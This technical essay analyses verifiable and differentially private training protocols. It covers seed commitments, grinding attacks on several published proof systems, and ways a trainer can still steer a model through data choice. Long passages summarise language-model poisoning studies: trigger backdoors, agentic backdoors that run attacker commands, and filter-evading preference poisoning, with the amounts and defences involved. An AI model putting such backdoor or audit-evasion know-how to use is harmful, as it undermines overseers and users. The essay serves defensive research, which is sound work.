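A complete specification and a public seed give outsiders everything they need to repeat a training run except the data. Anyone who can also see the finished model can test guesses about the data, and sometimes calculate the data directly.

In the parcel example, suppose an outsider knows three of the four delays (0, 2 and 4 days) and sees that the finished model predicts 4 days. From the public seed, the outsider works out that training started at w = 1 and that the unknown parcel D came last, in a minibatch with the 4-day parcel. The formula for the final weight becomes

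4 = 1/4 + 1/4 + (4 + D)/4,

so D must be 10. If the outsider knew the starting weight but not the order, there would be six possible answers: 10, 11, 12, 18, 20 and 22 days.

If the seed is public and the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, an outsider can test guesses about the training data by retraining the model. For example, someone who knows every record in a hospital's dataset except one patient's diagnosis could train one model for each possible diagnosis and see which one matches the released weights. The released model works like a cryptographic commitment without a salt, because no secret randomness stops outsiders from checking guesses against it.

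### Why the noise has to be secret

The usual protection is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from an algorithm's output. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001, replacing one person's record can raise an outcome's probability to at most about 1.73 times its original value, plus δ.

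The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. For each update, the trainer draws a random minibatch, computes each example's gradient separately, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and uses the result to update the weights. Shortening the gradients limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

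The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come entirely from the random numbers. For someone who knows the seed r, Train(D, r) is a single fixed model, and Train(D′, r) is normally a different one. If S contains only the first model, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 1. In practice, an outsider who knows r can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

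The guarantee also relies on nobody knowing which examples went into which minibatch. Suppose an update has a privacy loss of ε when the minibatch is known, and each example takes part with probability q. If the draw is secret, the loss falls to

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For ε = 1 and q = 1%, this is about 0.017. If the seed is public, everyone knows which updates used a given record, and the full loss of 1 applies to each of those updates.

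Without added noise, a secret seed does not protect the training data. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, reconstructed training images from a classifier's weights without knowing its seed. They assumed only that the attacker knows the training method, the number of examples and the kind of data, whereas earlier attacks of this kind assumed the attacker already knew every training example but one.

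One attack targeted image classifiers made by training new final layers on pretrained networks with 10 or 40 images. It used many similar classifiers, trained on other images, to train a separate network to reconstruct a training image from a classifier's weights. A reconstruction counted as a success if it was close enough to a real training image, with the threshold set so that only 1% of reconstructions would match an unrelated training set by chance. With 10 training images, the attack succeeded in 43% of cases for handwritten digits, 39% for faces and 22% for CIFAR-10 photographs. With 40 images, the rate fell to 4–5%. Adding enough noise to stop the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

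### Why a trainer would grind for noise

That loss of accuracy gives the trainer a reason to cheat. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, point out that a trainer could run DP-SGD repeatedly and keep the most accurate model, or pick unusually small noise values. Either way, the model would lack the privacy guarantee the trainer claims.

Grinding, or trying many seeds, can reduce the overall noise only slightly. The trainer can check each seed's noise without training, because the noise is computed directly from the seed. But the length of a vector of 10,000 noise values has a standard deviation of only about 0.7% of its average, so even the best of a million seeds would make the noise only about 3.5% smaller. A single noise value is much easier to suppress. About one seed in 125 makes a chosen value smaller than a hundredth of its standard deviation, so that it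 hides almost nothing. A trainer who can write the noise values directly, instead of only choosing the seed, can set them all to zero.

### Tossing a coin together

The seed therefore must be known only to the trainer, but the trainer must not be able to choose it. The solution is based on a protocol for tossing a coin over the telephone, which the cryptographer Manuel Blum published in 1981. One person commits to a bit, the other replies with a bit, and the two bits together determine the result. Applied to training, the protocol adds the trainer's secret share to the procedure of committing first and then waiting for a beacon.

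1. The trainer draws a random number k, its secret share of the seed. It publishes a commitment c_k to this number along with the usual commitment c and the number of a future beacon round.
2. The beacon publishes its value b, the public share. A verifier can supply b instead.
3. The trainer combines the shares bit by bit into r = k ⊕ b. The symbol ⊕ stands for an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are equal, so 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100.
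4. The trainer trains with the seed r, publishes the commitment c_w to the finished weights, and proves, without revealing k or r, that it followed these steps.

The statement it proves is:

there exist D, k and salts s₁, s₂ and s₃ such that c = Com(D; s₁), c_k = Com(k; s₃) and c_w = Com(Train(D, k ⊕ b); s₂).

If the seed is secret, the proof must also show that r was expanded correctly into minibatches and noise, which the verifier could check directly if the seed were public.

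For a fixed k, every value of b gives a different seed. If b is uniformly random and the trainer fixed k beforehand, all seeds are equally likely, no matter how the trainer picked k. A verifier that supplies b cannot control the seed either, because it does not know k.

Both protections depend on the commitment. If the trainer could open c_k to two different values of k, it could wait for b and then use the value that gives the better seed. If c_k revealed k, a dishonest verifier could force any seed r* by sending b = k ⊕ r*.

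The proof does not show that k is hard to guess. If a trainer sets k to zero, then r = b, which everyone knows, and the proof is still valid. A trainer who wants to expose the data could publish them, so the main danger is carelessness. If a trainer drew k from a generator seeded from a clock, as the NSA did for the NIST curves, outsiders would have only 86,400 candidates to try for each possible day, one per second.

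The starting weights can come from a public seed that anyone can check, because DP-SGD's privacy guarantee holds for any starting weights that do not depend on the private data. Only the noise and the choice of minibatches need the secret seed.

### What four recent systems protect

Four recent systems try to make hidden random choices verifiable. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that a trainer carried out DP-SGD correctly, and so does *VeriDP*, by Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* hides which examples went into each minibatch. *Verifiable Dropout*, by Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025), proves that a trainer switched off the units that a seed selects. The four systems differ mainly in whether anyone besides the trainer contributes to the seed.

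| System | Secret share | Outside share | Protection against grinding | Time to generate proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | Random number | Auditor's random number | Yes, if the auditor sends only one number per run | About 100 hours for 225 updates of a simple classifier |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Random number | None | No, only consistent use | 86 minutes for 20 updates of a network with 11 million weights |
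| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, private mode | Random number | None | No, consistent use at most | 17.9 seconds per update |
| Lee and colleagues | Signing key | Verifier's random number | Incomplete, because the trainer can vary its signature | Roughly 6–40 seconds for a layer with 128–2,048 values |

### A coin toss with a live auditor

Shamsabadi and colleagues use the coin toss with an auditor instead of the beacon. They reject the simpler option of letting the auditor see or choose the seed, because an auditor who saw it could learn about the data, and one who chose it could bias the training and blame the trainer.

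In their protocol, the trainer commits to the data and to k. The auditor replies with b and signs a hash of b and the commitment to k, so that the trainer cannot later substitute another value. The trainer then proves that the auditor's signature is valid, that the seed is k ⊕ b, and that running DP-SGD on the committed data with this seed produces the model.

The proof also has to generate the noise. It expands the seed into pairs of uniform random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, and the Box–Muller method turns each pair into two noise values:

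σC·√(−2 ln u₁)·cos(2πu₂) and σC·√(−2 ln u₁)·sin(2πu₂).

Proving the noise adds little to the total proving time. With 1,024 features, proving the gradient of one example took 0.32 seconds, and proving the noise for a whole minibatch took 1.09 seconds. For a minibatch of 100 examples, the noise would therefore add about 3%.

The gradients make the proof slow, so Shamsabadi and colleagues used a network pretrained on public images to extract features from each photograph, then trained a logistic regression on those features instead of training a deep network. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 91% accuracy with ε = 0.55 after about 100 hours. Each update weakens the privacy guarantee, so stopping after 25 hours gave a stronger one, ε = 0.28, with 88% accuracy.

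A trainer who wants a different seed has to ask the auditor for another number, and the auditor can refuse or count the requests. But the proof convinces only the auditor who took part, because everyone else has to trust that the auditor did not give the trainer several numbers to choose from. Taking b from a beacon would remove this weakness.

The order of the steps could still weaken the guarantee. In the protocol's overview, the trainer and auditor agree on the settings before they create the seed, but in the detailed algorithm they agree afterwards. If an auditor followed the detailed version, the trainer could propose settings that suit its seed.

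The second detail is that the tested version shuffles the data and splits them into minibatches, while the formula for ε assumes that each example joins each minibatch independently with a fixed probability. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which is common in practice, and say that their protocol could draw examples independently with negligible overhead.

### A hash in place of the auditor

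Abdolmaleki and colleagues wanted a proof that anyone can check later, without a live auditor. In their protocol, the trainer draws k and computes the seed as

r = k ⊕ H(Com(k) ∘ context).

The context consists of an identifier for the run, the numbers of the update and the minibatch, and the commitment to the dataset.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that this prevents grinding, but the trainer controls every input. Before publishing anything, it can draw k, compute the commitment and the hash, inspect the resulting noise, and draw again. The security proof assumes that the trainer draws k uniformly at random, so it does not apply to a trainer who tries many values and keeps one. Each attempt takes one commitment and one hash, not the complete new proof that Abdolmaleki and colleagues say it would require, because the trainer proves only the run it keeps.

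Their own formula replaces the auditor with a hash, although they write that doing so in Confidential-DPproof would lose the protocol's guarantee about the quality of the randomness.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend three measures against what they call the residual risk of grinding: logging the first commitments publicly before training, adding a beacon value to the context, and allowing only one proof per run identifier. The beacon value would turn the formula into a proper coin toss if the trainer publishes Com(k) before the beacon publishes its value. The other two measures do not prevent the trainer from making private attempts before the first publication.

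Under the protocol, the trainer could also choose the minibatches. The proof for each update checks that every example belongs to the committed dataset, but none of its listed steps derives the examples from the seed. The calculation of ε, however, assumes that they are drawn at random. The trainer also chooses the starting weights it commits to, and the proof checks only general constraints such as their number and range.

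The proof carries values from one update to the next, including the commitments to the data and the starting weights, but the protocol's last step does not list the commitment to k among them. A verifier should check that this commitment never changes. Otherwise, the trainer could redraw k for every update and gain far more than by grinding whole runs.

The paper also gives two versions of the seed formula, which is a more serious problem for privacy. In the formal definition and the version for federated learning, the seed is a hash of the context alone, without k. Everything in the context is public, so anyone could compute the noise and subtract it. A program that followed this version would pass verification but provide no differential privacy.

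The system can handle much larger models than Confidential-DPproof. The largest model tested was an image network with 11.2 million weights. On a single processor core, proving took about 8.4 seconds per training image, so one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would take nearly five days. Generating the noise took less than 4% of the proving time. The final proof is about 4 kilobytes, and checking it takes about 5 milliseconds.

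### Hidden minibatches

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds no noise, but its private mode hides the minibatches. A generator uses a random seed to select the examples. The trainer records the seed in the witness, the secret part of the proof, and never reveals it. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the data and hashes of the initial model and the rules, but it does not commit to the seed. It can therefore try many seeds and keep the one it prefers.

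It is also unclear whether the proof requires the trainer to follow the generator. According to the description of the experiments, the random draw of examples takes place inside the proof of each update. But the formal description of private mode requires only that the examples belong to the committed dataset and stay within quotas for categories such as medical texts. If the proof checks only this, the trainer can choose the examples by hand.

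The paper suggests alternating between the two modes, for example by making every tenth pass over the data public. Outsiders can then recompute the minibatches in the public passes, but a trainer who wants particular examples in particular places would put them there during the other nine passes.

The private mode hides the minibatches well. A program trained to guess from the proofs whether a given example was in a hidden minibatch did no better than chance. The released model may still leak data, as in Maciazek and Allison's experiments.

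Hiding the minibatches raises the proving time per update from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds and the size of each proof from 220 to 238 kilobytes. Over 10,000 updates, the total proving time rises from about 47 hours to 50. Protection against grinding would add very little to this. The trainer would publish a commitment to its random number along with the other three values, wait for a beacon's output, and combine the two into a seed. The proof would need to open one extra commitment and derive every minibatch from the combined seed.

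### Secret signatures for dropout

Dropout gives a dishonest trainer another set of choices, and Lee and colleagues cite an earlier attack that worked by selecting which units to switch off. In their system, the verifier sends a fresh random number. For each dropout layer and update, the trainer signs this number together with the identifiers of the model, update, minibatch and layer. The hash of the signature is the seed for that layer.

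This resembles the coin toss, with the trainer's signing key as the secret share. Nobody can predict the seed without the key, and the verifier's number prevents the trainer from preparing signatures in advance. The verifier must know the trainer's public key before sending the number, since the trainer could otherwise try one key after another.

The weakness is the use of Ed25519 signatures. Each signature contains a number that the signer is supposed to compute from the message and the key, but someone checking the signature cannot tell whether the signer computed that number or picked it freely. A dishonest trainer can therefore produce as many valid signatures on one message as it likes, each giving a different seed, and can do this separately for every layer and update. The signatures used by drand and Ethereum's RANDAO avoid this problem because each message has only one valid signature.

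Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of tampering: replacing the seed, stating a different dropout rate, and changing the layer's values. Their checks caught all three every time, but the researchers did not test a second valid signature. The proof covers only the dropout layer, so it does not show that the trainer used the layer's output in the rest of the training.

The verifier also learns the seed, because the trainer hands it over with the proof. The verifier can then work out which units dropout turned off, and only the layer's values remain hidden. This may be acceptable for dropout, but the same design would expose the noise in DP-SGD. To keep the seed secret from the verifier, the trainer would have to prove in zero knowledge that the signature is valid, as in Confidential-DPproof.

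Proving a dropout layer with 2,048 values took up to about 40 seconds. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a dropout layer processing a 1,024-token text has 786,432 values. If the time grows in proportion, proving this layer for one text would take about four hours. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest proving only a random selection of layers and updates, but this would often fail to catch a trainer who changes only a few of them.

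## What can still be manipulated through the choice and arrangement of the data?

Suppose the trainer commits to its data and settings before an unbiased seed arrives, then uses the seed exactly as the rules require. The seed determines the order of the items on the committed list, but the trainer wrote the list and decided what counts as one item.

### What a random permutation leaves in place

In the parcel example with a starting weight of 0, the model predicts 3.75 days only if C and D share the second minibatch. A random order of the four parcels gives this result one time in six. If the trainer instead commits to two items, one containing A and B and the other containing C and D, the seed shuffles only the pairs. The prediction can then be only 2.25 or 3.75 days, and the chance of 3.75 days rises to one in two.

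Language model training includes a similar step called packing. To use the hardware fully, the program joins documents into sequences of equal length, such as 2,048 tokens. If it packs before it shuffles, the documents in one sequence stay together under every seed, and the earlier ones can serve as context for the later ones. This affects a whole minibatch less than the parcels do, because a large run may use a thousand sequences per update. A verifier can remove this choice by requiring the program to shuffle the documents before packing them.

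Duplicates are harder to deal with. A permutation scatters the copies of an example but does not reduce their number, and with enough copies the trainer even regains some control over position. If an example appears k times in a list of a million, the chance that at least one copy lands among the last 1,000 is about

1 − 0.999^k,

which is 0.1% for one copy and 99.3% for 5,000. Three examples with 5,000 copies each would take up only 1.5% of the list, and there is a 98% chance that all three would appear near the end. With one copy each, that chance is one in a billion.

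Mixture weights do the same for whole sources, such as books, code or web pages. If 10% of the examples in the list come from books, a random minibatch of 1,000 contains 100 book examples on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Nearly every shuffled minibatch is therefore close to the mixture the trainer chose. In the parcel example, a second copy of D raises the average delay from 4 to 5.2 days, and a long run with small steps ends near 5.2 whatever the order.

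A curriculum is a schedule that introduces the data in phases, often from easy to hard. Choi and colleagues mention that their permutation generator could follow a randomised curriculum. Each additional phase leaves less of the order to chance if the seed shuffles examples only within phases. When phases are as short as one minibatch, the trainer chooses the whole data order. If the starting weights also come from the seed, the trainer must choose this order before it knows them, so it cannot calculate each step from the network's actual state. But the weaker backdoor attack of Shumailov and colleagues needed only a substitute model, not the actual network.

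| The trainer's choice | What the seed makes random | What the trainer still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | The whole order | Nothing |
| Copies of an example | The position of each copy | How often training uses the example |
| Mixture weights | When examples from each source appear | The share of each source |
| Packing before shuffling | The order of the sequences | Which documents share a sequence |
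| Curriculum | The order within each phase | Which examples belong to which phase |
| Number of passes | The order within each pass | How long training lasts |

A verifier could forbid duplicates and curricula, but honest trainers use both. For example, many developers end pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality text.

### Outcomes that nearly every seed produces

Let p(D) be the probability, over all seeds, that training on dataset D produces the outcome the trainer wants. With a beacon and a single commitment, the trainer has only one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(D). This restricts the trainer strongly if p(D) is 0.1% but hardly at all if it is 99%, and the trainer can influence p(D) through the choice of D.

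The trainer can also estimate p(D) before committing to anything, by training on D with its own seeds. If 20 such trial runs all succeed, it can be 95% confident that p(D) is at least 86%. If one fails, it can change the data and try again. A register of commitments would not show the trial runs or the discarded datasets, because the trainer registers only the final dataset.

The clearest cases of such outcomes come from data poisoning, in which someone adds examples to the training data to make the model misbehave. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name the lack of protection against poisoning as one of ZkAudit's two major limitations. The poisoner may be the trainer or an outsider who plants text on websites from which the trainer collects data. If an outsider poisons the data, an honest trainer will produce a valid proof that it trained correctly on poisoned data.

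### How little data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of poisoning during pretraining. The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

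One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The effect was no weaker in the larger models, though they had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning when they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

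Producing gibberish is simple, and a more useful backdoor may need much more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer through typed commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, so that the models would run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 600 million.

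That 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a string of rare characters. The success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%, with a single run for each amount. A few hundred documents are enough for some backdoors, but there is no evidence yet that they are enough for a reliable one of this kind.

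An outsider would also have to get the documents into the training data, an obstacle that a trainer poisoning its own data does not face. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks text injected into web pages as it goes through crawling, extraction and quality filtering, and measures how much of it reaches the final dataset. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that poisoned text can get through realistic versions of these steps.

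### Why shuffling does not weaken the poison

Hu and colleagues' only assumption about how the poison enters training is that the documents end up in random positions, which an honest permutation guarantees. The gibberish attack also used random positions, with three seeds for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of documents. Souly and colleagues report success with 250 documents in every combination, a total of 24 models. If all 24 runs succeeded, the share of seeds that would defeat the attack is probably below 12%.

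They also varied the arrangement of the data, using Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued its training with poisoned examples that taught it a backdoor, switching from English to German. In one test, they started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through the original training. At the same learning rate, the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned minibatches from each checkpoint. In another test, they varied the share of poisoned examples in a minibatch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such minibatches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The total number of poisoned examples mattered most.

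Concentrating the poison in a few minibatches made it somewhat less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, shuffling helps the attacker by spreading the poisoned documents out. In a run of 100,000 updates, a random order puts 250 poisoned documents into 250 different minibatches about 73% of the time, and otherwise only a few share a minibatch.

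Order had a larger effect in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack worked best with the poisoned examples spread evenly. With 100 or more of them, putting them all at the end worked about as well, unless the learning rate fell towards zero during the run. Putting them all at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed undid the effect. But a random order would almost never put them all at the beginning, since the chance that 100 poisoned examples all fall into even the first half is less than 1 in 10^30.

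Later training can remove a backdoor, but whether it does also depends more on the data than on the order. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. These examples showed the model answering German questions in English, so whoever wrote them knew what to correct. The later training in Hu and colleagues' experiments did not target the backdoor, and its success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

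### Data that arrive during training

In the cases so far, the trainer could commit to all the data before the seed existed. In reinforcement learning, the model's scored answers become the data for the next update. Those answers depend on the current weights, which depend on the seed, so the trainer can't commit to them before the seed exists. Choi and colleagues' protocol excludes reinforcement learning, as well as methods that train several models together and use one model's output as another's training data.

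If everything happens inside the trainer's computers, the trainer can commit to the recipe for the data instead. Let Q be the list of questions, G the program that generates and scores the answers, and U the update rule. With w_t as the weights and s as the seed, each step is

x_t = G(w_t, Q, H(s ∘ t)), followed by w_{t+1} = U(w_t, x_t).

If the arithmetic is exact and the trainer commits to Q, G, U and the rule for the starting weights before learning s, then s determines every answer and every update. This would work for mathematics problems with known solutions or for programs that automatic tests can check. The trainer can still write a scoring program that rewards the behaviour it wants, just as it can choose a dataset that encourages that behaviour.

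The recipe is not enough if new data come from outside during training, for example as ratings by people, conversations with users or live web pages. The trainer could commit to each new batch and then shuffle it with a fresh beacon value, but it would know the exact current weights when it put the batch together. Choi and colleagues' scheme defends against invented examples mainly by preventing the trainer from knowing what the weights will be when an example is used. Here the trainer loses that knowledge only gradually, as training moves through the batch. If the batch fills a single minibatch, the order makes no difference, and the trainer can calculate the effect of the update before committing to the batch.

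Large batches reduce this advantage. It would help more if someone other than the trainer recorded the data as they arrived. A company that employs the raters could sign and timestamp every rating, and the rules could require the trainer to use all of them. If the company were independent, the trainer could then neither invent ratings nor leave out those it disliked.

### Commitments by the owners of the data

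The same idea works for ordinary datasets. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) point out in *ZKPROV* that existing proofs of training do not show whether the data came from an approved source. In their system, an authority such as a hospital signs its datasets, and a zero-knowledge proof ties the model's answers to a signed dataset without revealing the data. To save computation, the system does not prove the individual training steps, so it cannot show which seed the trainer used. A verifier who cares about the seed would also need a proof of training.

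Signatures prevent the trainer from editing examples, but not from choosing among signed datasets. With 30 approved datasets, there are about a billion combinations. The trainer could do trial runs on some of these combinations and commit to the one that served it best. To prevent this, the verifier has to prescribe the combination or require all 30 datasets.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) combines a proof of training with a check of each training example's origin. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects a company of training a credit model on stolen records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before training. The company later proves that it trained correctly and, for every training example, whether that example is among the bank's records. An auditor can check both proofs without seeing any data.

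A verifier could instead require every example to belong to the committed set, which would be harder to evade. A company can hide a stolen record by changing one digit so that it no longer matches, but the same change to an approved record would make it fail the membership check.

Sharma's system handles only linear and logistic regression. In the largest test, with 23 features and minibatches of 256, proving one update took about 3 seconds. The origin check adds 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per example, or about 75 minutes and 20 gigabytes for a million examples. The system also has a serious gap because the trainer commits to the data twice, by columns for the proof of training and by rows for the origin check, and nothing yet proves that the two commitments contain the same data. A dishonest trainer could pass the origin check with approved records and train on others.

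### Audits of the committed data

The trainer can also answer questions about its data without revealing them. In the second part of ZkAudit, a user sends a function, and the trainer computes it on the committed data and weights and proves that the result is correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a copyright audit, which compares each training image with a protected work. The audit cost $108 for 1,020 training images, so auditing a million images at the same rate would cost roughly $100,000.

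This kind of audit works well for checking how the data is arranged. A function can count exact copies, compare each source's share with a declared limit, or look for suspiciously similar examples. The *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* protocol builds some of these rules into the commitment, which covers the data sources, the preprocessing, the licences and a quota for each category. But a quota would not stop the gibberish attack, since no practical limit on a source's share is as low as 0.00016%.

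Finding poisoned documents is much harder than counting copies. If poisoned and clean documents are about equally long, an auditor would have to read almost two million random documents from the 13-billion-parameter model's training data for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned ones. The auditor would also have to recognise it as poisoned. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, without the unusual formatting that a filter might look for.

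In some cases, individual examples may contain no recognisable sign of manipulation. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to prefer it. The strength of the effect varied. A Qwen3 model showed the planted preference in 96% of test answers when the target was Ronald Reagan and in 12% when it was Catholicism, compared with none after clean training.

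Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-based defences, and none consistently stopped the attack. The defences included a filter given the exact method and target, and a second model that rewrote every answer. Unlike the gibberish attack, this one depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Limiting the share of data from one source would therefore weaken the attack. The main experiments used datasets of only poisoned answers.

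An audit of committed data also assumes that the trainer used no other data. A proof that covers every update guarantees this, but checks that need less computation do not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss small additions. They detected undeclared program code that made up 5% of one segment of a GPT-2 run, or roughly 25 million of the segment's 490 million or so tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish attack had about 420,000 tokens in total, which is less than 0.1% of a segment that size.

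### Limits on settings and starting checkpoints

The training settings affect how many poisoned examples the trainer needs. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. A verifier can therefore make poisoning harder by prescribing a low learning rate, but 90 examples are still easy to write. Training on a random half of the committed data would not help much either. A trainer who needs 250 poisoned documents can commit to 600, and a random half will almost certainly contain at least 250 of them.

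Fixed settings are more useful against combinations of choices. With a curriculum, for example, a trainer could raise the learning rate during the phase that contains its preferred examples. Rules that prescribe one standard learning-rate schedule prevent this.

The starting checkpoint can matter more than any of these settings. ZkAudit and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* both allow training to start from a public pretrained model. Publishing the weights shows that the trainer did not alter them for this run, but it does not show how they were produced. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived all the later stages of clean training, so the final model could contain a backdoor even if those stages were perfectly proven and used an honestly chosen seed and harmless data.

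A verifier could require training to start from a checkpoint unrelated to the model that generated the data. This could help against subliminal learning, an earlier form of hidden influence, which Draganov and colleagues note largely fails when the two models have different origins. It would not stop their own attack, which worked between unrelated models.

To rule out a backdoor inherited from the checkpoint, the verifier would need evidence about the pretraining data and a proof of the pretraining run, starting from random weights. No working system can yet provide such a proof for the largest models.

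## Can a proof about the finished model replace control of the randomness?

To control the seed, a verifier needs a public source of randomness, a complete specification of the run and a way to handle abandoned attempts. It could avoid all this by asking for a proof about the final weights, regardless of how the trainer arrived at them. Tan and colleagues propose this as their remedy for grinding. It works where the training problem has one best solution, because the trainer can then prove that its model is close to that solution, whatever the seed.

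### Bounding the distance to the best model

Let w* be the best weights for the committed data. Tan and colleagues call a model w *ε-vicinal* if it lies within distance ε of w*:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ε.

The trainer can't compute w* exactly, but the slope of the loss at w limits how far away w* can be. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖², a common penalty on large weights, makes the bowl curve upwards by at least λ in every direction. The slope at w* is zero. Along the straight path from w* to w, it grows by at least λ per unit of distance, so at w it is at least λ‖w − w*‖. The length of the gradient ∇L(w) is the steepest slope at w in any direction. Therefore

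‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

The trainer proves that the right-hand side is at most ε:

there exist D, w and salts s₁ and s₂ such that c_D = Com(D; s₁), c_w = Com(w; s₂) and ‖∇L_D(w)‖ / λ ≤ ε.

This statement doesn't include the seed, the hardware, the order of additions or the number of updates, so the trainer can use ordinary software and discard as many runs as it likes.

In the parcel example, let the loss be half the average squared error, and let λ = 0.1. The gradient is (w − 4) + 0.1w = 1.1w − 4, and the best weight is 4/1.1, or about 3.636. At w = 3.64 the gradient is 0.004, which proves that the model is within 0.004/0.1 = 0.04 of the optimum. Its true distance is about 0.0036. The bound is 11 times too large because it divides the gradient by 0.1, the curvature guaranteed by the penalty, and the loss's actual curvature is 1.1. To prove ε = 0.01, the trainer must bring w within about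 0.0009 of the optimum. The models from seeds 17 and 18, with weights of 4 and 2, would both fail.

A larger λ tightens the bound but pulls the weights further towards zero, which can make the model worse. In tests on the Adult data across a range of λ values, the bound exceeded the true distance by less than 0.0006.

Rounding must also never make the proof understate the distance, so the proof represents each number by a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. It also replaces the sigmoid, the curve that turns a score into a probability, with two chains of straight lines, one below the curve and one above it. On Adult, these precautions added 0.0066 to 0.0082 to a bound that was otherwise below 0.00001, so nearly all of the distance that an honest trainer proves is an allowance for the proof's imprecision. Tan and colleagues note that more line segments would reduce this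 allowance with little overhead.

### What the trainer can still change near the optimum

For logistic regression, a small distance between weights guarantees a small difference between predictions. The sigmoid σ is never steeper than 1/4, so for a person with features x,

|σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)| ≤ ¼ · ‖x‖ · ε.

The Heart data have 121 features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a typical ‖x‖ is about √121 = 11. For an input of that size and ε = 0.01, the predicted probability differs from the optimal model's by at most 0.0275.

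Tan and colleagues tested this by drawing 1,000 models at random from within distance ε of the optimum and checking which predictions at least one of them flipped. As in their thousand-seed experiment, they called a prediction unconfident if its probability was between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Dataset | Confident, ε = 0.1 | Confident, ε = 0.05 | Confident, ε = 0.01 | Unconfident, ε = 0.1 | Unconfident, ε = 0.05 | Unconfident, ε = 0.01 |
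|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.43% | 0.01% | 0% | 99.84% | 70.38% | 15.52% |
| Bank | 0.76% | 0.01% | 0% | 99.47% | 70.37% | 15.87% |
| Adult | 0.95% | 0% | 0% | 89.28% | 51.30% | 10.14% |
| Chess2 | 3.10% | 0.10% | 0% | 93.65% | 53.30% | 11.64% |
| Chess1 | 2.48% | 0.34% | 0% | 92.56% | 56.14% | 11.30% |

When ε was 0.05 or more, a larger share of unconfident predictions flipped than the 43–49% in the thousand-seed experiment. A proof with ε that large can therefore give the trainer more power over borderline cases than grinding does.

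A dishonest trainer who wanted to change one person's result would choose the model deliberately rather than at random. Moving the weights directly along that person's features has the largest possible effect. With 121 features, the best of 1,000 random models achieves only about 30% of that effect, so a deliberate move at ε = 0.01 is about as powerful as the random test at 0.034. Random models at 0.05 flipped only 0.01% of confident predictions on Heart, so the protection there seems to remain strong.

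The bound is weaker for people with unusual features. If a yes-or-no feature applies to one person in 10,000, rescaling gives that person a value of about 100. The bound then allows a difference of 0.25, even at ε = 0.01. Tan and colleagues found that the bound was below 0.05 for most, but not all, records.

The proof hardly helps a borderline applicant, because the trainer can calculate a small change in the weights that reverses the decision, without training again.

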